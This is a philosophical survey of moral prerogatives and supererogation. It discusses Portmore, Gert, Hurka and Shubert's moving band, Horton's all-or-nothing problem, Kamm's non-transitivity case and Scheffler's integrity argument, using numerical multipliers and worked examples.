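Kagan raised a different problem. In the first choice in the earlier table, keeping nine units scores 18 and giving ten away scores 10, all things considered. If the agent gives, she does nothing morally wrong, but she acts against the balance of her reasons. The same is true of a woman who dies for two strangers when her own life counts ten times as much as a stranger's. Kagan thought that it is not irrational either to perform a supererogatory act or to refuse to.

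Raising the weight makes the problem worse, because more heroic acts become irrational. With a weight of 10, the woman may refuse to die for nine strangers, and dying for them is irrational. With a weight of 100, the same is true for 99 strangers. Except at an exact tie, an agent may refuse a sacrifice for others only when making it would be irrational.

Elizabeth Harman (2016) and Brian McElwee (2017) hold the reverse kind of view, on which moral reasons outweigh the others overall, so the hero does what she has most reason to do. Someone who refuses makes a mistake, but because the sacrifice would be so great, the mistake isn't morally wrong. The drawback is that an ordinary person who declines to die for two strangers now acts against reason.

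Portmore wants both acts to be rational. He starts from what Joseph Raz called the basic belief, that in most situations reasons permit any of several acts. In his review of *Commonsense Consequentialism*, Hurley explains that Portmore bases this on imperfect reasons, which support any of several equally good means to an end without favouring one of them. To find enough of these reasons, Portmore changes what rationality assesses.

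Portmore (2015), in *Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation*, compares maximal options, which are courses of action specified in every detail, rather than single acts. For example, walking in the park is not a maximal option if one can walk there fast, and walking there fast is not one if one can do so and then rest on a bench. A maximal option may cover a whole life. An act is permissible if some permissible maximal option includes it.

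Portmore has a separate argument for judging acts this way. Professor Horrible is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and he could do both if he intended to. But he intends to accept and then not write it, which would be worst of all. If we judge each act by what would actually follow from it, he should accept and write, and he should also not accept. Portmore avoids this contradiction by starting with the best complete course of action, which includes accepting.

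Suppose that a woman can either volunteer at a food bank or relax on each of two days, today and tomorrow. Portmore thinks that, taken as a whole, moral and non-moral reasons weigh about equally, so the best courses strike a reasonable balance between altruism and self-interest. She could volunteer today and relax tomorrow, or the reverse. These courses are equally good, and volunteering today is part of one while relaxing today is part of the other. She may therefore do either today without acting irrationally, although she would have more reason to relax if we compared only today's acts.

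This works for evenings at the food bank, but not for the woman who can die for two strangers. She would have no later years in which to balance the sacrifice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that Portmore accepts that her heroism is irrational. He thinks he needs to show only that most supererogatory acts are rational. That is a large concession, because giving up one's life for others is the standard example of a supererogatory act and the kind of sacrifice people most want a prerogative to refuse.

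Hurka finds the verdicts on whole lives no better. On this view, a saint who gives so constantly to famine relief that she lives just above the level of the people she helps has an unbalanced and therefore irrational life. Yet almost every one of her gifts is rational, because until near the end she could still have gone on to look after herself. It is odd that a life can be irrational when nearly every act in it is rational. Even a person who is only somewhat more generous than the required balance lives irrationally on this view.

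Portmore adds an imperfect duty to help others, like the one Noggle defends. Whether a person fulfills this duty depends on the life she actually leads, while the rationality of a single act depends on the lives she could lead. In the 2015 paper, Mr Scrooge helps others only once in his life, when he finds a five-dollar bill at eighteen and gives it to the Salvation Army. Portmore says that Scrooge was free to keep the money, since he had decades of opportunities to help ahead of him, but that over his whole life he fell far short of his duty. Portmore supposes, for the example, that a man like Scrooge would exceed this duty only by giving more than 20% of his time and resources over his adult life.

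The question of how large the prerogative is therefore arises again for whole lives. Someone who thinks the minimum is 5% and someone who thinks it is 50% can both call their figure a reasonable balance. But judging sequences of acts does not make every single act optional. A life in which a person lets a child drown to keep her clothes clean is worse, both morally and overall, than an otherwise identical life in which she saves the child.

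Gert thinks a sacrifice can be rational without years of self-interest to balance it. He distinguishes a reason's requiring strength, which is its power to make an act irrational to omit, from its justifying strength, which is its power to make an otherwise irrational act rational. If the reason to save a stranger's life has great justifying strength but little requiring strength, a person may rationally die to save the stranger or rationally refuse. *Perform a Justified Option* (Gert 2014) defends the distinction against Portmore and criticises his explanation of why people have so many rational options. Gert accepts an earlier criticism that he had considered only choices between two acts, and says he has changed his view to take every alternative into account.

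Gert holds that altruistic reasons never rationally require anything by themselves, so it would not be irrational to leave forty children seriously malnourished even if helping them took very little sacrifice. Portmore finds this unacceptable, as will many readers. A milder version could give altruistic reasons some requiring strength, enough to make it irrational to ignore the forty children but not enough to make it irrational to stay alive rather than die to help them.

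Hurley is surprised that Portmore resists the distinction, because Portmore's own theory relies on it to explain what is morally permissible. There, the woman's interest in staying alive can make it permissible to refuse to die for the strangers without making the sacrifice morally wrong, so it has more power to justify than to require. If her interest could work the same way in determining what is rational, it would permit her to refuse without making the heroic act irrational.

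## Hurka and Shubert: permissions with weights of their own

Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert built a moral theory on a factor of this kind, which can make an act permissible without making it required. In their chapter "Permissions to Do Less Than the Best: A Moving Band" (2012), they oppose the common view that prerogatives come from a conflict between a person's prudential and impartial reasons. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they instead trace prerogatives to two permissions that do not derive from anything else. Hurka later restated the view, with illustrative figures, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

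### Weighing a permission against a duty

Many duties hold only if nothing outweighs them. The duty to keep a promise to meet a friend for lunch is outweighed if a stranger needs an ambulance, but not if it starts to rain. Hurka and Shubert think permissions are weighed in the same way. A duty's strength is its tendency to make an act required, and a permission's strength is its tendency to make an act permissible. A permission to gain two units of good for oneself is stronger than a permission to gain one, because it outweighs some duties that the weaker permission does not.

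Suppose the woman's permission to save her own life is as strong as a duty to save ten strangers. If two strangers are in danger, the permission outweighs her duty to save them, so she may save herself. But she does not have to use the permission, so she may save the two instead. The same is true for any number of strangers below ten. If there are eleven, the duty is stronger and she must save them.

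A permission never becomes a requirement, however heavily it outweighs the duty. An agent therefore has a wide range of choice even if the strengths of both are exact, so Hurka and Shubert don't need Parfit's imprecise reasons.

So far these verdicts match those of Scheffler's multiplier with an M of 10, but a separate permission can do some things that a multiplier cannot. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Hurka and Evangeline Tsagarakis's "More Supererogatory" (2021) uses the gap between the permission and the duty to measure how far an act goes beyond duty. The gap is eight lives if the woman dies for two strangers and one life if she dies for nine. Dying for two is therefore more supererogatory, although it saves fewer people. The gap measures how far she was from having to make the sacrifice. It also grows with the stakes. If a life is worth 1,000 units and a headache 1, the gap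 is 8,000 units when she dies for two strangers and 8 when she takes on a headache to spare two strangers one each, although the ratio L/c is the same in both cases.

A permission can also protect something other than well-being. Suppose two careers would be equally good for a woman, but one would benefit other people slightly more. Her cost c is 0, so under a multiplier she must choose the more useful career. Seana Shiffrin and Theron Pummer have defended a permission that rests on freedom instead of ordinary costs. As Hurka describes it, she might have a permission to determine the main course of her own life that could be strong enough to outweigh the small extra benefit.

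### A limit on each side

The permission to favour herself explains why a woman may keep nine units instead of giving another person ten, but not why she may give another person nine instead of keeping ten. The impartial duty counts her own good the same as anyone else's, so it requires her to keep the ten. Scheffler's justification for prerogatives does not help, because it starts from people's special concern for their own projects and interests. As Slote pointed out, it is hard to see how that concern could support a permission to neglect them.

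Hurka and Shubert therefore add an agent-sacrificing permission, which lets an agent give her own good less weight than other people's. In Hurka's example the limit is two, so she may provide one unit of good for a stranger instead of two for herself, but not instead of three.

With both permissions, her freedom to choose has an upper and a lower limit. When the choice is between one unit for herself and some other amount for a stranger, she may choose either if the stranger would gain between half a unit and ten units. She must benefit the stranger if the stranger would gain more than ten units, and herself if the stranger would gain less than half a unit.

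A sacrifice can therefore be wrong because it is too large for what it achieves. Suppose death is a loss of 1,000 units, as before, and losing both legs is a loss of 400. Under a limit of two, the woman may give up at most 800 units to save a stranger's legs, so it would be wrong for her to die to save them. Many people would call such a sacrifice foolish or excessive, but fewer would call it immoral.

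### How the band moves

Most people think parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. Hurka and Shubert treat this as a difference in the strength of the duty. The permission to favour oneself stays the same, so a stronger duty outweighs it when less is at stake for others. If a mother's duty to her child is five times as strong as her duty to a stranger, and she need not die to save up to ten strangers, then she need not die to save one or two of her children, but she must die to save three. Parents who find this too lax must think either that the permission is weaker or that the duty to a child is more than five times as strong.

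The limit on sacrifice rises instead, because the stronger duty now supports the sacrifice. Hurka suggests that someone who may give up at most two units to provide one for a stranger might be permitted to give up to three or four for her child. A mother with a limit of three is therefore permitted to give up her life to save her child's legs, but not a stranger's.

The table shows how much the other person must stand to gain when the agent could have one unit herself.

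| Who would benefit | She must keep her unit | She may do either | She must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Below 1/2 | 1/2 to 10 | Above 10 |
| Her child, with a sacrifice limit of 4 | Below 1/4 | 1/4 to 2 | Above 2 |
| Her child, if both limits change fivefold | Below 1/10 | 1/10 to 2 | Above 2 |

Both limits are lower for the child than for a stranger, which is why Hurka and Shubert call their theory a moving band.

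But Hurka's figures for sacrifice do not follow from his figures for self-preference. If the duty to the child is five times as strong, the limit of two should rise to ten, as in the last row. Hurka's limit of three or four fits a duty only one and a half times or twice as strong. If the mother's duty to promote her own good is no stronger than her duty to a stranger, a fivefold duty to the child would support giving up as many as five units even without a permission. His three or four is probably best taken as showing only the direction of the change. If the factor of five applied on both sides, the band would move without narrowing, since its upper limit would still be twenty times its lower one. With Hurka's figures, the upper limit for the child is only six to eight times the lower one.

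### Duties not to kill

A duty not to kill is stronger still, so a permission outweighs it less often. In Hurka's example, where a killing must save at least 100 people, a permission worth ten never justifies killing by itself, but it can make a difference when the number saved is close to 100. A killing that saves 90 people might be permissible if the killer is one of the 90.

Judith Jarvis Thomson and others reject even this, because they think benefits to the killer in particular can never make a killing right. Kagan challenges them to explain why a cost to the agent then counts against a duty to help.

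Jonathan Quong takes a position in between. Suppose a man has been thrown off a cliff and will crush a woman below unless she vaporises him with a ray gun. Many people think she may fire. The man has done nothing wrong and seems to keep his right not to be killed, so Quong explains the verdict by her permission to give special weight to her own life. The fact that a bystander, who has no such permission, may not fire on her behalf supports his explanation. But Quong denies that she may save herself by throwing an innocent person in front of a runaway trolley.

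On Hurka's figures, a permission worth ten can't outweigh a duty worth 100, whether the man is falling or standing still. Anyone who allows the ray gun and forbids the throwing must therefore hold that the duty not to kill is much weaker in the ray gun case, and explain why.

### Requiring strength and justifying strength

In Gert's terms, the permission to favour oneself has justifying strength but no requiring strength. On the usual picture of weighing, the reasons for an act go on one side of a scale, the reasons against it go on the other, and the heavier side wins. Tucker (2021) points out in *Weighing Reasons Against* that a single scale works only if every reason has the same proportion of justifying to requiring strength. In that case, no reason could help to make an act permissible without also helping to make the alternative wrong.

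Tucker's own model uses two scales. To find out whether the woman may keep her own good, we compare the justifying strength of her reasons to keep it with the requiring strength of her reasons to give. To find out whether she may give, we compare the justifying strength of her reasons to give with the requiring strength of her reasons to keep. The moving band fits this model if each unit of good has the following strengths.

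| Whose good | Requiring strength | Justifying strength |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 1 | 10 |
| A stranger's | 1 | 2 |

An agent may keep s units for herself instead of giving a stranger o units if 10 × s is at least o, and she may give if 2 × o is at least s. The band for a stranger, where she may do either, therefore runs from half of s to ten times s. If the justifying strengths were 1 instead of 10 and 2, she would have a choice only when o equalled s.

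As with any prerogative, a person's own good has extra strength only when she is the one choosing. In Pummer's *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, a person may keep her own arms rather than save a stranger's life, but she may not save one stranger's arms rather than another stranger's life.

The theories differ more over why people have these permissions than in their verdicts. Hurka and Shubert treat the permissions as basic, while Seth Lazar derives them from the moral status of persons. He argues that people matter in themselves and are not merely places where value occurs. If a woman had to sacrifice her interests whenever doing so did the most good, and could never sacrifice them otherwise, what she must do would depend on her interests and not on her. Unlike Scheffler's argument, this one supports agent-sacrificing permissions as directly as agent-favouring ones. It also supports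 limits on the permissions, since the people who need her help have the same status as she does.

Daniel Muñoz derives both permissions from rights that a person has against herself. Other people's rights forbid her to take what is theirs unless they consent. Her own rights can't forbid her to sacrifice what is hers, because she consents to what she does, but they let her refuse to give it up. The same rights therefore explain both permissions, which is an advantage of the account. But if her consent is enough to make a sacrifice permissible, it is hard to see how any sacrifice could be too large. Someone who thinks it wrong to die to spare a stranger a mild burn needs a further principle.

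### Whether the theory leaves out prudence

Hurka concedes that a theory with only permissions about one's own good leaves out a personal, non-moral reason to do what is best for oneself, which many philosophers consider essential. The theory can still give a person a duty to promote her own good, because the impartial duty covers everyone, but it then treats self-neglect as a moral failing. Sider's Gallant, who stays at home when he would have enjoyed a film, seems imprudent rather than immoral.

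A defender could add a prudential reason to the theory, but it would have to be weak. Otherwise dying for two strangers would be irrational, as it is on Portmore's view. The extra strength that lets the woman refuse must therefore be purely justifying. This seems the right kind of amendment, but it only relabels the reason to look after oneself from "moral" to "prudential".

The label matters less when self-neglect seems entirely innocent. Michael Cholbi's *Must I Benefit Myself?* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of self-neglect. Josephine does some good for others when she would have done more good overall by benefiting herself. Igor refuses to evacuate, which benefits nobody. Agent-sacrificing permissions fit Josephine's case, but it is less clear that they cover Igor, or the woman in Slote's example who declines a free chocolate bar.

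Suppose the woman's duty to promote her own good has a strength of 1 per unit, and her permission not to promote it has a strength of 1/2 per unit. She may then give up two units to provide one for a stranger, because the permission and the stranger's gain together equal her loss. But she may not decline the chocolate, because declining it benefits nobody and the permission is only half as strong as her duty to take it. If we raise the permission to 1 per unit, she may decline the chocolate, but she may also die to spare a stranger a mild burn.

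A permission whose strength grows more slowly than the good at stake avoids both results. For example, it could match the first ten units of her own good in full and only half of every further unit. She would then be permitted to decline the chocolate or a film for no reason, but to die for a stranger only if the stranger would otherwise lose at least 495 units. The rising multiplier works the opposite way, since it strengthens the permission to favour oneself as the stakes grow. Igor's refusal to evacuate would still be wrong if it put his life at serious risk.

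### What fixes the weights

Hurka offers ten, two and five only as illustrations. If the permissions are basic, their strengths can't be calculated from a deeper principle, so the numbers have to come from judgements about cases. Helen Frowe, among others, doubts that any weight gives acceptable results in every case. Letting the weight grow with the sacrifice helps, but it adds another quantity to choose.

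The theory does require these judgements to be consistent with one another. Suppose someone thinks that a woman may refuse to die for ten strangers but must die for her only child. Her permission is then at least as strong as her duty to the ten strangers and weaker than her duty to the child. The duty to the child is therefore stronger than the duty to the ten, so if she can save either her child or ten strangers at no risk to herself, she must save the child. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must give up one of the first two judgements. A multiplier with a different value for each relationship would not reveal the conflict, because each value gives only the ratio between the permission and the duty in that relationship.

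The harder objection is that a basic permission explains nothing. In the abstract of a seminar talk, Katie Steele describes a popular answer to the puzzle of how an act can be morally better without being required. It separates the standpoint that determines which acts are permissible from the standpoint that ranks the permissible ones. She argues that this only pushes the paradox one step back. The same objection applies to Hurka and Shubert. Someone who does not see why the woman may save herself when saving the two strangers is better will hardly be satisfied to learn that she has a strong permission to save herself.

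Hurka's best reply is that the same objection applies to duties. "Permitted" and "ought" can each be defined in terms of the other, since an act is permitted exactly when it is not the case that one ought not to do it. He sees no reason to regard either as more fundamental. Ross took several duties as basic and did not derive their strengths from anything else. Someone who accepts a basic duty to help others, with a strength known only from cases, can't reject a basic permission merely because its strength is also known only from cases.

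## Choices among three or more options

Scheffler's rule (L ≤ M × c) compares the act an agent prefers with each better alternative, so a choice between two acts requires only one comparison. A third option adds comparisons and can make one of the original acts wrong while leaving the other permissible. The loss an agent may let others suffer therefore depends on her other options.

### Saving nobody, one child or both

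In "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017), Joe Horton imagines that two children face a deadly threat. A woman can do nothing, save one child or save both, and her arms will be crushed if she saves one or both. Suppose that losing her arms is a loss of 1 unit, each child's death is a loss of 4, and M is 10.

| Comparison | c | L | 10 × c | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving nobody rather than one | 1 | 4 | 10 | Permissible |
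| Saving nobody rather than both | 1 | 8 | 10 | Permissible |
| Saving one rather than both | 0 | 4 | 0 | Wrong |

She may save nobody or both children, but she may not save only one. If she had been unable to save both, she would have been permitted to save one child or nobody. A dual-ranking view that counts her own good ten times in the second ranking gives the same results, because saving both beats saving only one on both rankings, while saving nobody comes first on the second.

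With only two options, the size of her prerogative is a single limit on L. Here she may save nobody, which means a loss of 8 units to the children, but she may not save only one, which means a loss of 4. This is because, according to the abstract of a talk by Gordon-Solmon (2020), the woman's prerogative protects only her interest in keeping her arms, so if she gives them up, she has a duty to rescue both children. If she could save three children by the same sacrifice, refusing would mean a loss of 12 units to them, and she would have to save them all.

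Pummer's 2019 article *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* applies the same reasoning to charity. A donor may be free to keep her money but act wrongly if she gives it to a charity that saves a few people when another would save many more. Pummer considers the reply that people may use what is theirs as they please, whatever the cost to them. He thinks any such permission is too limited to justify saving one person rather than many at the same price.

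*Something Is Okay!*, in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, defends the opposite verdict, that people may go some way towards benefiting others without going all the way. According to its abstract, this is a blow to the effective altruist claim that people who do good should do what is best. But anyone who accepts this verdict in Horton's case has to explain why the woman may leave the second child to die when saving it too would require no further sacrifice from her.

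### If she will not save both

Suppose the woman dislikes one of the children, so she would give up her arms to save the other but is not going to save both. Horton used the seemingly obvious principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, people ought to do the first rather than the second. For example, someone who won't say anything nice should say nothing rather than something nasty. But the principle also implies that the woman should let both children die rather than save one, which Horton found implausible.

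He avoided this result by denying that she may save nobody. On his view, only someone unwilling to make the sacrifice may refuse it. She is willing to lose her arms for one child, so she can't use that loss to excuse herself from saving both. She ought to save both, and if she won't, she ought to save one.

Pummer raises two difficulties for Horton's view. The first is that anyone who makes a sacrifice must have been willing to make it, so on this view nobody who makes one does more than her duty. Horton was aware of this and thought that supererogation could lie in what people are willing to give up. The second is that two people might face the same choice and both keep their arms, one after agonising over a sacrifice she was willing to make and the other without a qualm. On Horton's view, only the first would have acted wrongly. The more generous person would therefore have the smaller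 prerogative.

Pummer rejects the principle instead. In his example, one button saves a hundred children, and a second saves the same hundred and also prevents a different child from losing a foot. Pressing either drops the rescuer into red-hot coals, where she dies in agony. It seems that she may refuse to press either, and that pressing the first is wrong because pressing the second would be no worse for her. By Horton's principle, someone who won't press the second button must therefore let the hundred children die. Pummer thinks she may press the first, given that she won't press the second. The woman in Horton's case may likewise save one child if she is not going to save both.

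Others try to preserve the view that a wrong act is morally worse than a permissible one. Muñoz reports in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* that Portmore denies, in a 2019 book, that there is more moral reason to save one child than to save nobody. Portmore thinks moral reasons must always favour a permissible act over a wrong one, since otherwise permissions could not depend on reasons. Seth Lazar and Christian Barry argue that once the woman can save both children, saving only one becomes a gratuitous way of letting the other die, and so is morally worse than doing nothing. But even if saving one insults the child she abandons, it saves the other's life, and it is hard to believe that two deaths would be morally better.

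Muñoz accepts that a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. Scheffler's rule implies the same. If we count the woman's arms as well as the children's lives, saving nobody preserves 1 unit of value, saving one child preserves 4 and saving both preserves 8. Saving only one is wrong because she loses her arms either way, so she has no excuse for not saving both. Saving nobody is worse but permissible, because keeping her arms gives her an excuse.

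To find out what she may do if she won't save both children, Muñoz and Pummer's *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* sets that option aside and compares the rest in pairs. Only saving nobody and saving one remain, with a c of 1 and an L of 4, so she may do either, though saving one is better. If she saves one, she still acts wrongly, because she could have saved the second child as well, but she has no duty to let the first one die instead.

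### A sacrifice that comes in parts

The third option has a stranger effect if the multiplier grows with the sacrifice. Suppose an agent's options are (10, 0), (5, 45) and (0, 90), where the first number is her own good and the second is the good of others. The multiplier M(c) is 5 for a loss of 5 units and 20 for a loss of 10. She may therefore let others lose up to 25 units to avoid the smaller loss and up to 200 to avoid the larger one.

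If she can only keep everything or give everything, she may do either, because others lose 90 units if she refuses, which is under the limit of 200. If she can also give half, keeping everything becomes wrong, because giving half would benefit others by 45 units, which exceeds the limit of 25 for a loss of 5. Giving only half is wrong for the same reason, since giving the other half would benefit others by another 45 units. Adding the option of giving half therefore makes it a duty to give everything, which was optional before, even though giving half is itself wrong.

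A multiplier that rises with cost can permit a donor to keep her fortune when her only other option is to give all of it, yet require her to give all of it once she can also give half. If she can give any amount, each gift can be compared with a slightly larger one that costs her only a little more. If each further unit also does no more good than the one before, the rising multiplier protects her no better than a fixed multiplier set at its lowest value. Money and time can be given in almost any amount, so the extra protection would matter mainly for sacrifices that can't be made in small amounts, such as a leg or a life.

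Cost limits have the same weakness. Suppose K is 2,000, and a woman can save half a billion people by suffering a loss of 1,000, or a billion people by suffering a loss of 2,000. Each step, from no loss to 1,000 and from 1,000 to 2,000, adds a loss smaller than K, so she must suffer the full 2,000. She could have refused that loss if there had been no halfway option.

A constant M avoids the problem. If others gain more than M times what she loses on each half, they also gain more than M times what she loses on the whole, so she already had a duty to make the full sacrifice before the halfway option appeared. In the example, the ratio is 9 for each half and for the whole. With M at 5 she must give everything, and with M at 20 she may choose any of the three options.

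With a constant M, adding an option can still make it wrong to keep everything. If M is 10 and the middle option is (5, 80) instead of (5, 45), she must give at least half, because others would gain sixteen times what she loses. But she need not give the rest, because she would lose 5 more units and others would gain only 10. This seems reasonable, since she can now do a lot of good while losing little.

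A defender of the rising multiplier can get a similar result by measuring every loss from a fixed starting point, here (10, 0). The first 5 units the agent gives up are then worth 25 units of other people's good, and all 10 are worth 200, so the last 5 are worth 175. The table compares the two ways of measuring.

| Comparison | L | Limit if each loss is measured afresh | Limit if losses are measured from (10, 0) |
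|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping everything rather than giving half | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| Giving half rather than everything | 45 | 25 | 175 |
| Keeping everything rather than giving everything | 90 | 200 | 200 |

The agent must now give half but may keep the rest. Mulgan's calculations for Affluent, who owed some of her income to Oxfam, worked this way because the weight on each dollar depended on how much she had already given up.

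It isn't obvious where the starting point should be. Suppose the agent gave half yesterday and can give the other half today. If we measure from her position this morning, the limit is 25 and she must give the other half, so spreading the demands over two days brings the problem back. If we measure from her position before yesterday's gift, she may stop, but her past sacrifices count, and we must decide how far back to go. Pummer's proposal that the permission grows with everything a person gives up for others amounts to starting at the beginning of her life.

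### Kamm's lunch appointment

Frances Kamm argued in "Supererogation and Obligation" (1985) that permissibility is not transitive. An agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch, but she could instead save a stranger's life by giving up a kidney, or she could do nothing. She may do nothing rather than give the kidney, and she may give the kidney rather than keep the promise. If permissibility were transitive, she would also be permitted to do nothing rather than keep the promise. But she may not break her promise just to sit at home.

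Scheffler's rule gives all three verdicts even with a constant M. Suppose the kidney is worth 1 unit to her, the stranger's life is worth 4, her friend would lose 0.1 if she missed lunch, and M is 10. She may keep the kidney, since 4 is less than 10. But going to lunch would be no worse for her than staying at home, so her c is 0 and she may not let her friend lose even 0.1. Muñoz calls prerogatives "comparative" because the harm of giving up a kidney can excuse her from donating it, but not from keeping a promise she can keep without donating.

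Horton's case has the same structure. The woman may save one child rather than nobody, and nobody rather than both, but she may not save one rather than both. The added option makes the more generous of the original two acts impermissible in Horton's case, and the less generous one impermissible in Kamm's.

Kamm's own explanation was that keeping the promise can demand greater efforts of the agent, while saving a life can justify setting aside more of her other duties. Muñoz objects with a combined case in which the agent can keep the promise, do nothing, save one stranger or save two, and either rescue involves the same injury. The chance to save two makes it wrong to save only one, but she may still keep the promise. If saving one had more justification than keeping the promise, whatever made saving one wrong would also make keeping the promise wrong.

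The sacrifice that comes in parts violates a stronger kind of transitivity. One option beats another if an agent who had only those two would have to choose it. If the agent's loss is measured separately for each pair of options, giving everything beats giving half, and giving half beats keeping everything, but giving everything does not beat keeping everything. Kamm's and Horton's cases have no such chain, since each contains only one pair in which one option beats the other. The chain always leaves the agent a permissible act, because nothing beats the impartially best option, but it makes her duty depend on how finely the sacrifice is divided.

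Measuring from a fixed starting point removes the chain. One option then beats another only if it ranks higher both impartially and on a second score, the good of others minus the agent's weighted loss. This second score is 0 for keeping everything, 20 for giving half and −110 for giving everything. If one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. Kamm's kind of intransitivity remains, because giving half beats keeping everything, while giving everything beats neither.

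Portmore is less willing to give up transitivity. If one reason can justify acting against a second, and the second can justify acting against a third, he finds it hard to deny that the first can justify acting against the third. He discusses three cases from Dale Dorsey that together seem to be a counterexample. Gus may spend an inheritance on a car rather than on saving ten people, and Roy may beat a man up for money that will save ten people, but Stan may not beat a man up to buy a car.

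Portmore's answer depends on who the ten are. If they are close relatives, Gus must save them. If they are strangers, Roy may not beat anyone up, because he owes help to only a certain number of strangers over his life. If he wanted to save ten more, he would do better to give up some holidays. This answer is plausible for Dorsey's cases, but it is harder to see how it would help with Kamm's, where Portmore would have to deny either that people may miss lunch to save a life or that they may keep their kidneys.

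Here too, the agent may already have ruled out an option. If she has decided to miss lunch, she can only give the kidney or spend the afternoon at home, and giving the kidney does more good. Pummer's 2019 rule would require her to give it, because the rule allows an act only if it was permissible among all the original options or is the best of those left. Kamm doubted that breaking a lunch date could leave anyone with such a duty. Muñoz and Pummer agree with her, and their later rule compares the two remaining options directly. Losing a kidney is enough to excuse the agent from saving the stranger, so she may stay at home, although she still wrongs her friend by doing so.

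## Integrity and personal projects as the reason for prerogatives

A rule such as Scheffler's multiplier sets how much an agent may refuse to do, but doesn't explain why she may refuse at all. Philosophers have proposed several reasons. A good reason might also settle how large a prerogative is, and whether an agent very unlike a human being could have one.

### Williams's objection from integrity

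Bernard Williams gave the best-known reason for prerogatives in 1973, in a book written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. He objected to what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do.

Suppose a woman has spent twenty years building a music school. A warlord in another country starts to starve a province, and she could do more good by closing the school and joining the relief effort. A utilitarian has to tell her to close it. Williams thought this demand alienates a person from her actions, because they no longer come from the convictions she has built her life around. He called it a literal attack on a person's integrity, by which he meant the unity of her actions with her deepest commitments, not her honesty.

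Scheffler found it unclear which feature of utilitarianism undermines integrity. The problem can't be that the woman must give up the school when things get bad enough, since almost every view except egoism agrees. Nor can it be that another person caused the famine, since she would also have to close the school if a drought had caused it.

He traced the problem to consequentialism's requirement that people devote time and energy to their commitments in strict proportion to the impartial value of doing so. But people acquire commitments without first asking what these contribute to the general good, and they care about them out of proportion to that contribution. On this reading, the objection applies to every consequentialist theory, whatever it counts as good.

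A consequentialist might respond by adding integrity to the list of goods to promote. Scheffler thought this inadequate, because the woman would still have to run her life by the strict proportion.

A better reply is that the requirement can't separate her from her projects if she has never heard of it. Consequentialism is about which acts are right, so it can imply that people should believe something else if that would do more good. John Rawls would have rejected this reply, because he thought a morality should work when everyone publicly accepts it. Williams said that if utilitarianism demands only that people think in whatever way is best, "utilitarianism has disappeared". The consequentialist can answer that a theory may be true even if few people ought to believe it. People who debate whether to pursue nuclear weapons research already distinguish what is true from what it would be good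 for people to know.

Scheffler left this dispute open because he thought the case for prerogatives did not depend on it. Even if consequentialism undermines integrity, its defenders can say that its other advantages matter more. A prerogative therefore needs a deeper justification either way.

### Scheffler's argument, step by step

Kagan reconstructed the deeper justification roughly as follows.

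1. Each person has her own point of view, from which her projects matter to her out of proportion to their impartial value.
2. An adequate morality must take account of the nature of persons, so it may not ignore this independence.
3. There are at least two rational ways of taking account of it, which Scheffler called maximization and liberation.
4. Liberation is at least as adequate as maximization, so there is a good reason to include a prerogative in a moral theory.

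Few people would deny the first premise. The second relies on Rawls's remark that the correct principle for regulating anything depends on the nature of that thing.

Scheffler's third premise is weaker than the one he first considered, which was that consequentialism simply ignores the independence of the personal point of view. He decided that this was overstated, because a sophisticated consequentialist can agree that people need projects in order to flourish, and can count the hardship of giving one up. She then aims for as many people as possible to pursue their plans as successfully as possible. This maximization strategy requires the woman to close her school if doing so would let two other people carry out equally important plans. Her loss is included in the total and has no further moral weight, even for her.

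On the liberation strategy, independence is also a fact about how people act. They don't usually see the world impartially or act from impartial concerns. A morality can reflect this by letting them give their projects more attention than impartial value alone would justify. The woman may then keep the school open, within limits.

Each side can claim to take persons more seriously. A maximizer will point out that prerogatives leave some people unable to carry out plans they could otherwise have carried out. A liberator will reply that maximization responds only to the effects of independence and not to independence itself. Scheffler found no clear standard for comparing the two, and allowed that the choice might depend on a person's ultimate moral attitudes. He concluded only that liberation is one rational response to the nature of persons, and did not claim that it refutes consequentialism.

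### Kagan's charge that liberation has no rationale

Kagan rejected even the modest conclusion. He accepted the core of maximization, because if it is hard for people to abandon their projects, any theory of the good should count that hardship. But he could find no comparable reason for liberation, which permits people not to promote the overall good on the grounds that they typically don't. He asked why it is rational to respond to that fact with a permission. The reason can't be that whatever people will do anyway is permissible, since that would quickly lead to egoism.

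He also argued that a limited prerogative gives the personal point of view only partial independence. The woman may care about her school more than any finite multiplier M allows. In that case Scheffler's theory, like consequentialism, sometimes requires her to treat the school as less important than it is to her. Only egoism would fully reflect her concern, so Scheffler needs a reason not to adopt it.

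This criticism also shows why the argument can't determine M. If M matched how much more people actually care about themselves than about strangers, a man who cared a thousand times as much would have an M of 1,000, while a woman who cared twice as much would have an M of 2. The most selfish people would then owe the least. If M is the same for everyone, its value must come from something other than the strength of their concern. The four premises therefore support an M above 1, but they give no reason to choose 2 over 1,000.

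Kagan suggested two ways to repair the argument for prerogatives, though he wasn't sure that either could succeed. One is to argue that a requirement always to promote the good could not motivate people as a genuine moral requirement must. The other is to argue that commitments and close relationships are valuable and need some protection from the demands of the general good. Either repair would imply a rough size for the prerogative, which would have to be large enough for people to be able to comply, or for their relationships to survive.

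Lazar, in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, argues that these reasons protect too little. Most people could bring themselves to give up one evening every two weeks to help others without wrecking their lives, yet many regard doing so as optional. He adds that these reasons may also protect too much, since people can sometimes pursue a project only by harming someone. The first objection won't persuade anyone who, like Singer, thinks people are obliged to do more than is commonly believed.

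### Authority and autonomy

Fiona Woollard's argument that people's bodies and time are their own rests on authority rather than concern. According to Muñoz (2019), in *What We Owe to Ourselves*, it also makes the size of a prerogative depend on how a loss comes about. Suppose a runaway train is about to hit a stranger. A man need not stop it by putting his most prized possessions in its way. But if the train is heading for both the stranger and the possessions, and he can save only one, he must save the stranger.

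In both cases the man would lose his possessions by helping and the stranger would die without help, so c (the man's sacrifice) and L (the loss to others) are the same. No single multiplier can therefore give both verdicts. Woollard's ground implies that a prerogative is larger when helping would use up what belongs to the agent, but it doesn't determine how much larger.

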